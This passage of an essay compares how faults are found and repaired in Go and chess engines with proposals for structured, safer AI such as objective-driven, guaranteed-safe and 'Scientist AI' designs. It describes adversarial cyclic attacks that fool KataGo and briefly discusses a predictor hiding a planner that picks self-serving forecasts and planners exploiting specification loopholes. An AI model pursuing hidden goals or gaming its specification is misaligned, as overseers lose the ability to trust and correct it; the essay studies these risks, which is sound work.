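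Self-play is another possible cause. A network that plays only against itself has the same blind spots as its opponent, so it may not learn to exploit them.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They didn't test the networks of a larger design that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't show how KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 would do.

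### Learning the trick from game records

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games. Anyone could inspect its code, network and search trees. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Rings are rare in normal games, and a search record would have shown high scores across many lines of play, with no sign that they were wrong.

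An auditor who suspected rings could have found the fault by changing a single stone. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the vision transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%. This test resembles the ones with harmless stones, except that the auditor has to know which shape to try.

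Pelrine learned the trick by studying records of the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat virtually anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go engine, both lost to Pelrine when searching with 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more engines.

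As in anti-computer chess, a person who knows the weakness can predict which kinds of positions the engine will misjudge. This remained true after retraining. Pelrine beat KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with a large ring. But copying a narrower version of the attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked for Pelrine only when KataGo didn't search.

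Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the June 2022 network. They compared its internal numbers on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, where only one position had a ring. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (grids of numbers that cover the board) changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. Moving a stone when the ring was already broken didn't cause this board-wide change. The same channels also differed between this network and a later one trained on ring positions.

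These channels respond to rings, but the error may begin earlier, because the two networks started to diverge clearly around layer 21. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether altering the channels would make KataGo judge rings correctly, so they haven't shown that the channels cause the mistake.

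## How are faults found and repaired in each design?

Wang and colleagues stopped one attack on KataGo with a single hand-written rule, but retraining never fully fixed its weakness against rings of stones. Repairs to hand-written and learned parts can also be compared within Stockfish, which combines hand-written scoring rules, a hand-written search and a neural network. Its developers publish a note with every change, and the website Next Chess Move reprints these notes on pages titled "Dev Builds".

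### The node-count signature

Programmers often check a repair with unit tests, which run one part of a program and compare its output with a known correct answer. Chess for All Ages (2015) explains that such tests can confirm that an engine generates legal moves but can't test its strategy, because the testers don't know the correct move. To test strategy, Stockfish's developers have relied since 2013 on games played on Fishtest, their network of volunteers' computers.

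Before a test starts, the developer runs a command called "bench". It searches a fixed list of positions with fixed settings and prints the total number of nodes, for example 4,190,940. The search is repeatable, so a different total means the new code searches differently. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for engine programmers, calls the number a "fingerprint" of each change. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires every note to end with the new number or the words "No functional change".

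An unchanged node count is weaker evidence, because searching the fixed list of positions may never run the altered code. Herchen (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251203-1132*, added a missing condition to code that tracks threatened pieces on newer processors. The bug hadn't affected the standard run. In a deeper run, the faulty version searched 218,349,728 nodes, while a version for older processors searched 178,140,156. After the repair, both versions searched the smaller number of nodes.

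### The sequential probability ratio test

If a change alters the search, the new version plays the old one until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses. For example, hypothesis 0 might be that the change gains nothing, and hypothesis 1 that it gains 5 Elo points. The program compares them by calculating a log-likelihood ratio, which Debian's *SPRT.cpp* writes out as code:

LLR = W · ln(w₁/w₀) + D · ln(d₁/d₀) + L · ln(l₁/l₀)

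W, D and L are the wins, draws and losses so far. The small letters are the probabilities of each result under hypothesis 1 and hypothesis 0. The test stops when the ratio leaves the range between

ln(β / (1 − α)) and ln((1 − β) / α)

Here α is the accepted risk of passing a change when hypothesis 0 is true, and β is the risk of rejecting one when hypothesis 1 is true. With both at 5%, the limits are −ln 19 and ln 19, or about ±2.94.

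Suppose half of all games end in draws. If the change gains nothing, the changed engine wins 25% of games and loses 25%. If the change gains 5 points, the engine wins about 25.7% and loses 24.3%. Each win adds 0.0284 to the ratio, each loss subtracts 0.0292, and draws add nothing. After 1,100 wins and 1,000 losses, the ratio is 2.0 and the test continues. After 1,135 wins and 1,000 losses, the ratio is 3.0 and the change passes.

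Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes several refinements to this method. Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible totals from two losses to two wins, so a test needs many fewer games. The two versions swap colours within a pair, so an opening that favours White helps each once. Fishtest also measures gains in "normalized Elo", which accounts for how much results vary, so that the length of a test doesn't depend on the share of draws. It runs a separate statistical check for volunteers' computers with suspicious results.

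A new idea normally has to pass two tests. In the first, each side has ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and the test compares the hypothesis that the change gains 0 points with the hypothesis that it gains 2. In the second, each side has six times as long, and the hypotheses are gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points. By the usual approximation, a change that gains nothing would pass both tests about once in 1,700 attempts.

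Approved bug fixes and simplifications take an easier "non-regression" test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 points. A change that makes no difference passes one such test about 90% of the time, and one that weakens the engine by half a point still passes about two times in three.

The tests measure whether a change wins games, and nobody has to explain why it does. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the network was replaced with one trained by a faster method. The new network had fewer zeros in its internal numbers, which made it slower, and it seemed to benefit more from longer games. The note calls the causes of both effects "unclear". The network failed a non-regression test at a short time limit after 376,800 games, but it passed two tests at very long time limits and was added to the engine.

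### A scoring rule for blocked positions

Rybka misjudged the blocked position against Nakamura because it had extra material, and Stockfish could also shuffle its pieces in such positions without making progress. Anyone watching Stockfish's games can see this fault, and a programmer can look for the terms in the code that cause it.

In January 2021 a Stockfish developer changed two hand-written rules, according to Next Chess Move's *Improve play for closed positions*. One gave the attacking side a small bonus for keeping more pawns on the board, which made closed positions slightly more common and so raised the risk of shuffling. The developer therefore also made the score shrink as the fifty-move count rose, so that the search would look at pawn breaks sooner.

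Because the score shrinks as the count grows, a score that Stockfish stored at a low count may be wrong at a high one. The developer therefore made the program treat stored positions differently as the count grew, and the change passed its short test after 26,184 games. Shrinking the score can also lead an engine to give up most of a pawn just to reset the count, as the example from the 2022 code showed. Test games may not reveal such a fault, because they measure a rule's average effect, and gains in most positions can outweigh losses in a few.

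Developers remove hand-written terms in the same way. One example in Stockfish's testing guide is a recently reintroduced multiplier that adjusted the network's score according to the number of pawns. Its removal passed non-regression tests of 38,008 and 91,232 games, with no argument about whether the term made sense in chess terms.

### Stalemates that the search missed

In chess, a player who has no legal move and isn't in check draws by stalemate. A losing player whose king and pawns can't move may therefore get a draw by giving away their last rook or queen, if the opponent takes it.

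Stockfish often detected too late that a sacrifice would force a draw by stalemate. After a user reported the fault, pb00067 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232*, traced its causes, using one thread and a lightly filled table of stored positions to get stable results. The quiescence search never checked for stalemate, because checking at every final position would take too much time. Another rule pruned checks that lose material, including the sacrifice that forced the draw. Scores from the quiescence search could also overwrite correct draw scores in the table.

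The network mattered too. In one test position, Stockfish 16 found the drawing sacrifice in less than a second, while version 16.1 took about a minute and a half and version 17.1 took three minutes. pb00067 still made the repair in the search. The new code checks for stalemate when the side to move has just lost its last rook or queen and has only its king and pawns left. It also keeps certain sacrifices that the pruning rule used to discard, and protects finished games in the table from being overwritten.

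These changes gained no measurable Elo, so a developer who cared only about rating would have had no reason to make the repair. In the long non-regression test of 401,556 games, the new version won 101,612 and lost 101,776.

A later change broke the function that checks whether a king or pawn can move, and pb00067 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250702-1631*, restored it. The next month, Geschwentner (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250817-2035*, fixed a rare bug in the same function, which sometimes read past the end of its list of moves. An unexpected node count in someone else's test had revealed the bug. Geschwentner tested the repair on ordinary openings and on a set of stalemate positions. The stalemate set is a better check for side effects because stalemate tricks are rare in normal games.

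Sometimes a complete repair would weaken the engine too much. In 2020 a user reported that Stockfish had blundered in a tournament because it reused a stored score close to the fifty-move limit. According to joergoster (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848*, storing the move count with every position would address the cause but generally loses Elo. As a partial repair, the developers made the program stop relying on stored scores after 45 moves without a capture or pawn move. In *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058*, pb00067 (2025) fixed searches that got stuck. Several similar versions of the fix passed the tests, and the developers chose the simplest.

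### Bugs in recent releases

Repairs and improvements can introduce faults elsewhere in the program. Stockfish 17.1 fixed a bug in "cursed" wins that, according to the version's notes, was caused by printing full lines to checkmate. Cursed wins are endgames that one side can win only by going past the fifty-move limit. They are draws in ordinary play but can count as wins in correspondence chess, where the limit doesn't always apply.

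Stockfish 18 fixed a rarer bug, which its release notes link to threefold repetition, pins and en passant. En passant is a capture that a pawn can make only immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares. The bug probably lay in how the program labelled positions. If it recorded an en passant capture that was illegal because the pawn was pinned, it would treat two identical positions as different and miss a draw by repetition. According to *Dev Builds » 20260415-1835* (rn5f107s2, 2026), Stockfish now records the capture only when it is legal. The rules of chess define the correct behaviour in such cases, but there is no comparable standard for correcting a misjudged middlegame position.

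### A fortress that the small network misjudged

Stockfish 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network, faster but less accurate than the main one, for positions in which one side had a large material advantage. In 2026 a developer called Shawn noticed a test game in which Stockfish had misjudged a fortress. According to anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, one side was so far ahead in material that every position in the search went to the small network. An auditor could find this cause because ordinary code decided which network to use.

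Nobody worked out which weights caused the fortress to be misjudged. Instead, anematode deleted the small network and sent every position to the main one. The change failed two non-regression tests, losing about 3 Elo points in short games and half a point in very long ones. The developers accepted it anyway because it spared them from training and maintaining two kinds of network. So changes normally enter the engine by passing tests on Fishtest, but people can overrule the results. According to Stockfish's notes for version 19, the removal made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed.

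When no second network is available, developers can change the training examples. Dietrich Kappe trained a Leela-style network called Ender only on endgames. It scored some drawn endgames at about 2.5, as if one side were winning. Kappe reports in *Leela endgame training* that the scores fell to about 0.2 after 10% of the training games began with a random fifty-move count. Games that start near the limit probably end in more draws, which would train the network to predict fewer wins. Testing this repair required retraining the network.

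A search-free network has no search rules to repair, so its developers must retrain it or add code around it. Ruoss and colleagues added code to handle repeated positions. Retraining can make other parts of a network's play worse, as happened with Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained network.

### Correction history

Stockfish's correction history repairs some of the network's scores without retraining. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version of this feature:

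1. The program searches a position and compares the result with the network's immediate score.
2. It stores the difference under the position's pawn structure, giving deeper searches more weight.
3. When it meets another position with the same pawns, it adds the stored correction to the network's score.

The first version limited the total correction to 32 internal units, a small fraction of a pawn, and a single search could contribute at most half of that. It skipped positions where the best move was a capture. It passed tests of 128,672 and 97,422 games.

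The method corrects only errors that the search has exposed, so it couldn't fix a mistake like KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones. The corrections are stored in a table and don't change the network, so they are lost when the table is cleared.

In December 2025 the developers let threads share their corrections (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, 2025). A score in one thread can now depend on what another thread has just searched.

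### Errors that pass from Leela to Stockfish

People can't find a wrong judgement by reading a network's weights, so an auditor has to trace it to the training data. Stockfish's developers first trained its networks on the engine's own scores and now train them on Leela's. By June 2021, they were using positions from Leela's self-play, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) links to the data.

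If Leela misjudges a type of position, training pushes Stockfish's network toward the same mistake. Fishtest may not reveal the mistake, because the old version of Stockfish probably learned from Leela too and won't exploit it. For the same reason, agreement between Leela and Stockfish is weak evidence that a score is right. Stockfish's search is independent of Leela's and can expose some of these errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many remain.

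Good records at least let an auditor trace a network back to its source. Each network's file name contains the first twelve digits of its SHA-256 hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, so changing a single weight will almost certainly change the code. *Dev Builds » 20251117-1300* (VandeVondele, 2025) links a new network to the exact version of its training recipe, a file that lists the stages of training. Stockfish 18's developers describe the new system as automated and reproducible.

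Training again from the same recipe may not produce the same network. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* reproduces part of an earlier training command, which took its random seed from a shell variable that changes from run to run. Such runs can produce networks that prefer different openings, as happened with McGrath and colleagues' AlphaZero networks. An auditor with the recipe can still remove a suspect set of positions, train again and check whether the fault disappears, but one run with the positions and one without couldn't separate the effect of the data from chance.

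### Checking against perfect play

Programs build endgame tablebases by working backwards from checkmates, so each entry gives the result with perfect play. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free set for seven pieces.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows results for the stronger of their two networks.

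| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

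Search removed at least about 98% of the mistakes in every row. The remaining ones were more likely in rarer types of position. With queen against rook, the policy erred in about 2% of drawn positions and 0.15% of won ones, and draws made up only 3.4% of the total. It also tended to make more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions share. Rare positions probably appear less often in self-play, which would make this a fault in the training data, but Haque and colleagues didn't count the training positions.

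A small amount of search occasionally made Leela play worse. In one position, pushing a pawn to d4 wins and moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value output rated the king move higher. Leela played the king move with up to 1,600 search passes. After about 2,200 passes the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 Leela played the pawn move. The researchers used the search record and the tablebase to trace the error to the value output.

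Sadmine and colleagues ran Stockfish 15.1 and a newer Leela without search on endgames of up to five pieces. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. They limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850 to match the engines' strength, which may have caused some of its mistakes. Stockfish's oddest failures came with queen and rook against a pawn. In 87% of the won positions it misplayed there, White was already attacking the pawn. Human players rarely miss such a capture, so a tester guided by human experience might not have tested these positions.

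Developers also use tablebases for repairs. Nurnberg (2026) reports in *Dev Builds » 20260524-1220* that Stockfish often played trivial endgames badly in tournaments and failed to find the mate. The common tablebases count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, not to checkmate. With king and queen against king, White has no pawn to push and no useful capture, so the count is the distance to mate. Stockfish now detects these cases and plays the fastest win. The note is marked "No functional change" because the standard node count stayed the same, even though the engine plays differently when it has tablebases.

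### Copied code and copied networks

Disputes over who wrote an engine have led to some of the closest inspections of code and networks. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which runs the computer world championship, ruled that Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, had copied from the engines Fruit and Crafty, and took away Rybka's titles. Rybka's source code was secret, so the investigators reconstructed parts of it from the finished program and compared Rybka's evaluation terms with Fruit's. Rajlich denied the charge, and critics argued that similar terms can come from shared ideas rather than copied code.

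Fat Fritz 2, a hybrid engine that the German company ChessBase sold from 2021, used Stockfish's search with small changes and a different, larger network. Stockfish's developers sued over the terms of their free software licence. In a 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed not to sell programs containing Stockfish code for a year. Comparing the code could establish where the search came from, but not what the network had learned from.

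Testers now ask about both the search and the learned evaluation. In the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), a tester declined to rate a new engine until its author had replaced both of Stockfish's networks with one trained from scratch. A matching hash would expose an exact copy of a network file, but not a new network trained on another engine's scores.

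## What is claimed for structured AI, and what does structure cost?

Stockfish's developers could trace the missed stalemates to particular search rules because the engine's parts do separate jobs. Several researchers want to build general AI systems this way and argue that it would make them safer. Their designs differ in which parts people could read, and therefore in which of the four abilities they offer.

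### Objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a design that closely resembles a game engine. LeCun (2026) calls it an objective-driven architecture, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A perception module turns what the system senses into a description of the current situation.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the situations that would follow.
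4. A task objective scores how well those situations accomplish the task, and guardrail objectives check them against safety constraints.
5. The planner tries other sequences and settles on the best one that passes the checks.

In a chess engine, the rules serve as the world model and the evaluation function as the task objective. Programmers code the rules exactly, whereas LeCun's world model would learn from video and other sensory data.

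LeCun (2025) wants systems that are "controllable & safe" by design instead of through fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour). In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that large language models depend on fine-tuning. He also told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that predicting the consequences of actions is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

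These promises are mainly about forecasting what the system will do. If the guardrails are strict, the system won't carry out a plan that it predicts will break them. Some repairs should also be simpler, because an engineer could change a guardrail without retraining the world model.

Suppose a household robot compares three plans for clearing a table, which take two, four and six minutes. Its world model predicts that the fastest plan will spill hot coffee on someone, so a guardrail rejects that plan and the robot chooses the four-minute one. An auditor could trace this choice much like a move in a search tree. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the coffee will stay in the cup, the guardrail will allow the fastest plan. KataGo's search failed similarly against rings of stones because it relied on a network that rated the rings as safe.

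The plans may also be harder to read than an engine's principal variation, which anyone can play through on a board. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss AlphaGo and AlphaZero as successful examples of search. LeCun argues that an intelligent system should search in "an abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language. The predicted situations would then be lists of numbers, and an auditor would need something like concept probes to interpret them.

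### Specifying the objective

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). People would have to write the part of the system that determines what it ultimately pursues, and Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write it so that a very capable system would treat people well. When a system is divided into parts, engineers know where the objective goes, but they still have to decide what it should be.

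In their interview, James Manyika asked LeCun about a related problem, that search needs an objective but scientists exploring out of curiosity may not have one. LeCun replied that a system could estimate how reliable its own predictions are, try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its world model. That would give the system a way to explore, but an engineer still wouldn't know how to write a safe guardrail. LeCun wasn't replying to Byrnes, though, since Manyika had asked about science, not safety.

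A good planner can make a badly written objective more dangerous, because a planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one that the objective greatly overrates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI's planning power could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. For a similar reason, an engine's score for the move it chooses tends to be too high, by about 0.77 pawns in the earlier example with ten equally good moves and by about 1.6 pawns if there were 1,000.

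Game engines have some protection against evaluation errors, because when a search reaches checkmate, the result set by the rules replaces the evaluation function's estimate. Rybka's search didn't reach far enough for this to help against Nakamura. Few tasks outside games have such an exact final result.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs meant to prove that a system will stay within its limits. Each design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

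The AI that proposes the actions can remain a black box, so the guarantee would let people predict a limit on failures but not predict individual decisions or trace their causes. Regulators and other outsiders could also carry out one part of an audit by checking the proof and debating the specification.

Endgame tablebases offer something similar, but only for positions with up to seven pieces. If a tablebase lists a position as won, the win holds against every defence. Any kind of engine can play the moves, as long as each move keeps the win.

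Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. At level 4, an automated tool feeds inputs to the system and uses the responses to find others that might fool it. The programs that learned to beat KataGo worked similarly. They found serious faults, but each improved version of KataGo lost to a new adversary, which supports the view that testing alone can't give a guarantee.

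World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. LeCun's learned world model would probably start at level 1, so the two proposals differ more than they appear to in their diagrams.

A proof about a plan is only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

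(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of error (ε = 0.001), the chance of making no errors is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. In chess, ε is zero for a correctly written program, because the rules describe the game completely.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for such proofs. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and people, cells and machines are too complicated to measure and describe in the necessary detail. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies:

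- The world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- An AI could threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

Chess engines give a reason to doubt the second reply, because an accurate model may exist only inside a network that nobody can read. Stockfish's network judges positions better than the classical evaluation, yet researchers can describe only part of what it measures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to be readable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours and proving the plan safe for all of them. A self-driving car could assume that any pedestrian might step into the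 road at any moment, but it would then have to pass every pedestrian very slowly.

They also propose watching the system while it runs. If events depart from the model's predictions, a simpler backup system takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that strong planners need very accurate specifications, but reply that most other approaches to safety need an objective or specification too. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, once a system keeps the yearly risk of a collision below a required one in a million, it gains nothing by reducing the risk further, whereas a system told to score as many points as possible can always gain more from a loophole. This requirement reduces the incentive to exploit flaws in the specification, although a planner might still use a loophole to satisfy it.

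### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the dangers of a planner by building an AI without one. Their Scientist AI would have no goals in the world. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. As a guardrail for another AI, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

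This design is meant to forecast harm and let people trace the system's answers. A person could keep asking why each argument in an explanation is justified, as scientists do in peer review. But an explanation shows how the system reached an answer only if the reasons in it affected that answer. Leela's network often found the right move and then discarded it in its final layers, so sound reasoning inside a network doesn't always determine its output.

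A common worry is that training might produce a hidden planner inside the predictor. An election forecast, for example, can influence the vote, so a system with hidden goals could choose forecasts that serve those goals. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect anything, so that its answers couldn't influence events there.

The worry is reasonable given what researchers found in Leela. Its designers left looking ahead to the search program, but the network also learned to do some of it during training. A learned part can therefore end up doing work that the designers assigned to another part, although looking ahead in chess is very different from having a hidden goal.

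Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They would also train it to estimate how reliable its own answers are. Those estimates would have to remain accurate in unfamiliar situations, unlike KataGo's confidence during cyclic attacks.

### Interpretable models and neurosymbolic AI

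The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants people to be able to read the model itself, which would help them trace its decisions and repair its faults. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a black box can misdescribe how it works. The surrogates for Stockfish's network have this problem, since they only partly reproduce its scores.

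Rudin also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes, mainly on data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. Chess positions are different, because a knight's square indicates little about who is winning until a program combines it with the positions of the other pieces. So although Stockfish became much stronger when a network replaced its readable evaluation, that is not strong evidence against Rudin's claim.

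Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supports neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero as examples because both have a hand-written tree search. The main promised benefit is more dependable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which would make failures easier to forecast. However, KataGo is also such a hybrid, and it lost to a program that beginners can beat. A supporter of neurosymbolic AI could reply that KataGo has explicit rules for legal moves but relies on its network to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this judgement was what failed.

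### The Bitter Lesson

All these proposals face the objection that systems with more built-in structure will lose to systems that learn more. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of it in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, improved them at first, and eventually fallen behind those who used general methods and more computing power. His examples include chess and Go.

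Stockfish's evaluation function fits this pattern. The first network led the classical evaluation by about 93 Elo points in August 2020, and the gap had grown to about 250 points by the time the developers removed the classical code in 2023. Both numbers are inexact measures of the strength lost by keeping the evaluation readable. The first comes from a network that the developers expected to improve quickly. The second is partly due to the developers having stopped work on the classical evaluation while developing the search to suit the network.

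The classical evaluation was still very strong. In the forum thread *Isn't it possible by training a network on games of the desired strength range?*, the user schahmatist tested Stockfish 16 without its network. It seemed to be 30 to 40 Elo points stronger in blitz than the last version from before the network arrived, and still ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines. The evaluation had hardly changed in the three years between the two versions, so most of the gain probably came from the search. This is one user's estimate, but it fits amchess's remark in Soszynski's thread that the classical evaluation was "better than any human being". A readable evaluation leaves an engine too weak to win the championship, but this matters very little to someone who only needs it to beat people.

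Stockfish was slightly stronger with its classical code alongside the network than without it. Its developers called that code "probably the best of its class" but deleted it to save maintenance. They could have kept it for comparison, but they couldn't have used it to explain the network's scores.

The search program survived, which also fits Sutton's argument that search and learning are the two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. People who cite his essay against every kind of structure overlook that he included search. Search-free networks remain far weaker than the best engines that search. Stockfish's search also contains a great deal of human knowledge, including rules for pruning moves and for recognising stalemates. Those rules have lasted so far, although *The Bitter Lesson* gives no reason to expect them to.

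### Hand-designed inputs

The classical evaluation never led to new inputs for the network, but people's ideas about which features matter returned in November 2025 in the form of threat inputs. According to Next Chess Move, these inputs appeared first in the engine Monty and then in Yukari and PlentyChess. Stockfish's version took more than half a year of work and a discussion of over 11,000 messages.

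Each threat input stands for one piece attacking or defending another, such as a white knight on f3 attacking a black pawn on e5. The classical evaluation also counted threats, but it gave each kind a fixed bonus. The new inputs only indicate that a threat exists, and training determines how much it matters.

The new network passed three tests against the old one, with estimated gains of about 2 Elo points in short games, 4 in long games and 7 in very long ones. These estimates are probably a little high, because each test stopped as soon as the evidence was good enough. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 as a whole, which also had an improved search.

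Stockfish's network could in principle compute threats from the positions of the pieces, but it has only a few layers and must run very quickly, so giving it the threats directly probably saves computation. Leela's much larger network works without such inputs, and a follower of Sutton might expect Stockfish to drop them if faster computers make a larger network practical. For now, the developers are adding more of them, such as the inputs for pairs of pawns in Stockfish 19.

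Stockfish lost a different kind of structure, its separate scoring of lopsided positions. It used to score them first with the classical evaluation and later with the small second network, but since 2026 a single network has scored every position.

### Stockfish and Leela in recent championships

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game final. Stockfish and Leela met in four finals between late 2018 and July 2020, when Stockfish still used its classical evaluation. Each won two, and Stockfish scored 198 of the 400 points. Stockfish has won all nine of their finals since it adopted a neural network, scoring 499 of the 900 points according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela and the tournament's hardware also changed over those years, so the improvement can't be credited to the new evaluation alone.

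Stockfish won the most recent of those finals, in 2025, by 57.5–42.5. Leela missed the 2026 final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* lists Stockfish first in the qualifying division with 35 points, a newcomer called Reckless second with 34, and Leela third with 31. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41 in the final. Leela remains close in shorter events, and lost the November 2026 TCEC Cup final by only 12.5–11.5.

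All eight engines in the 2026 qualifying division combine a hand-written search with a neural network evaluation. Competition has therefore removed both hand-written evaluations and search-free play from the top level. The champion, Stockfish, has a small network, many hand-written search rules and inputs that people designed. Leela relies more on learning and has won less often in recent years. This doesn't show that Stockfish's design is better in general, because the two engines run on different hardware. Stockfish also learns from Leela's evaluations, so part of its strength comes from Leela's larger network.

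### Which parts survived

Stockfish's developers chose what to keep mainly by playing strength and ease of maintenance. Some readable parts survived this selection.

| Part of Stockfish | What happened to it | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | Kept | Exactly which moves are legal and when a game ends |
| Search and pruning rules | Kept and often changed | Each rule, but not the combined effect of millions of steps |
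| Classical evaluation | Removed in 2023 | The chess concept behind each part of a score |
| Separate evaluation for lopsided positions | Removed in 2026 | Which evaluation scored a position |
| Network inputs | Expanded in 2025 and 2026 | What each input stands for |
| Network weights | Took over from the classical evaluation | Very little |

Engines kept the rules and the search loop but lost the part that explained a score in chess terms. Dalrymple and colleagues expected something like this. They argued that a world model may be easier to make readable than a policy, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

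The parts of structured AI most likely to survive competition are therefore explicit constraints and a planning program. A readable account of why one outcome is better than another is less likely to survive. The world model may or may not stay readable. In chess it is readable because people wrote the rules, but LeCun's would be learned, as Stockfish's evaluation now is.

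## Do the advantages seen in games carry over to general AI systems?

A chess engine's search record is useful to an auditor partly because of how programmers built the engine, and partly because of the game it plays. Four features of board games help:

- The rules are exact, so anyone can work out the position after every move in a line.
- Both players see the whole position.
- The rules define a win, and nobody disputes the definition.
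- A tester can repeat a decision, or change one detail and repeat it, at almost no cost.

Most tasks outside games lack at least one of these, and many lack all four.

### What an auditor loses without each condition

A planner for chess or Go can list the legal moves and compute the next position, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A self-driving car's planner has to predict what happens next. Suppose it predicts that a cyclist will keep left, but the cyclist swerves and the car brakes too late. The cause may be too little search, a bad score for the situation or the wrong prediction, and the auditor has to find out which.

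Poker shows how hidden information makes decisions harder to audit. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who sees only their own two cards has to allow for 1,225 possible opposing hands. Good players also bluff at random, so a program that plays perfectly may fold a hand once and raise with it the next time. Losing to a better hand doesn't prove the raise was a mistake, so an auditor has to judge the decision by what the program could have known at the time.

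Developers can't easily tell whether a repair worked when there is no agreed definition of winning. Stockfish's developers accept a change after counting wins and losses over many thousands of games. A company that repairs a medical advice program has no such measure. It can ask doctors to grade the answers, but training on those grades may favour convincing answers over correct ones.

The time it takes to repeat decisions limits how rare a fault testers can find. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, the chance of missing it in 30,000 independent decisions is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A chess engine that takes a tenth of a second per move can make 30,000 decisions in 50 minutes. A program that makes ten decisions a day about a factory's deliveries would need more than eight years. Testers can feed it old records, but those don't show how suppliers would have reacted to a different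 order. A simulator could estimate those reactions, but the audit would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

### MuZero's learned model

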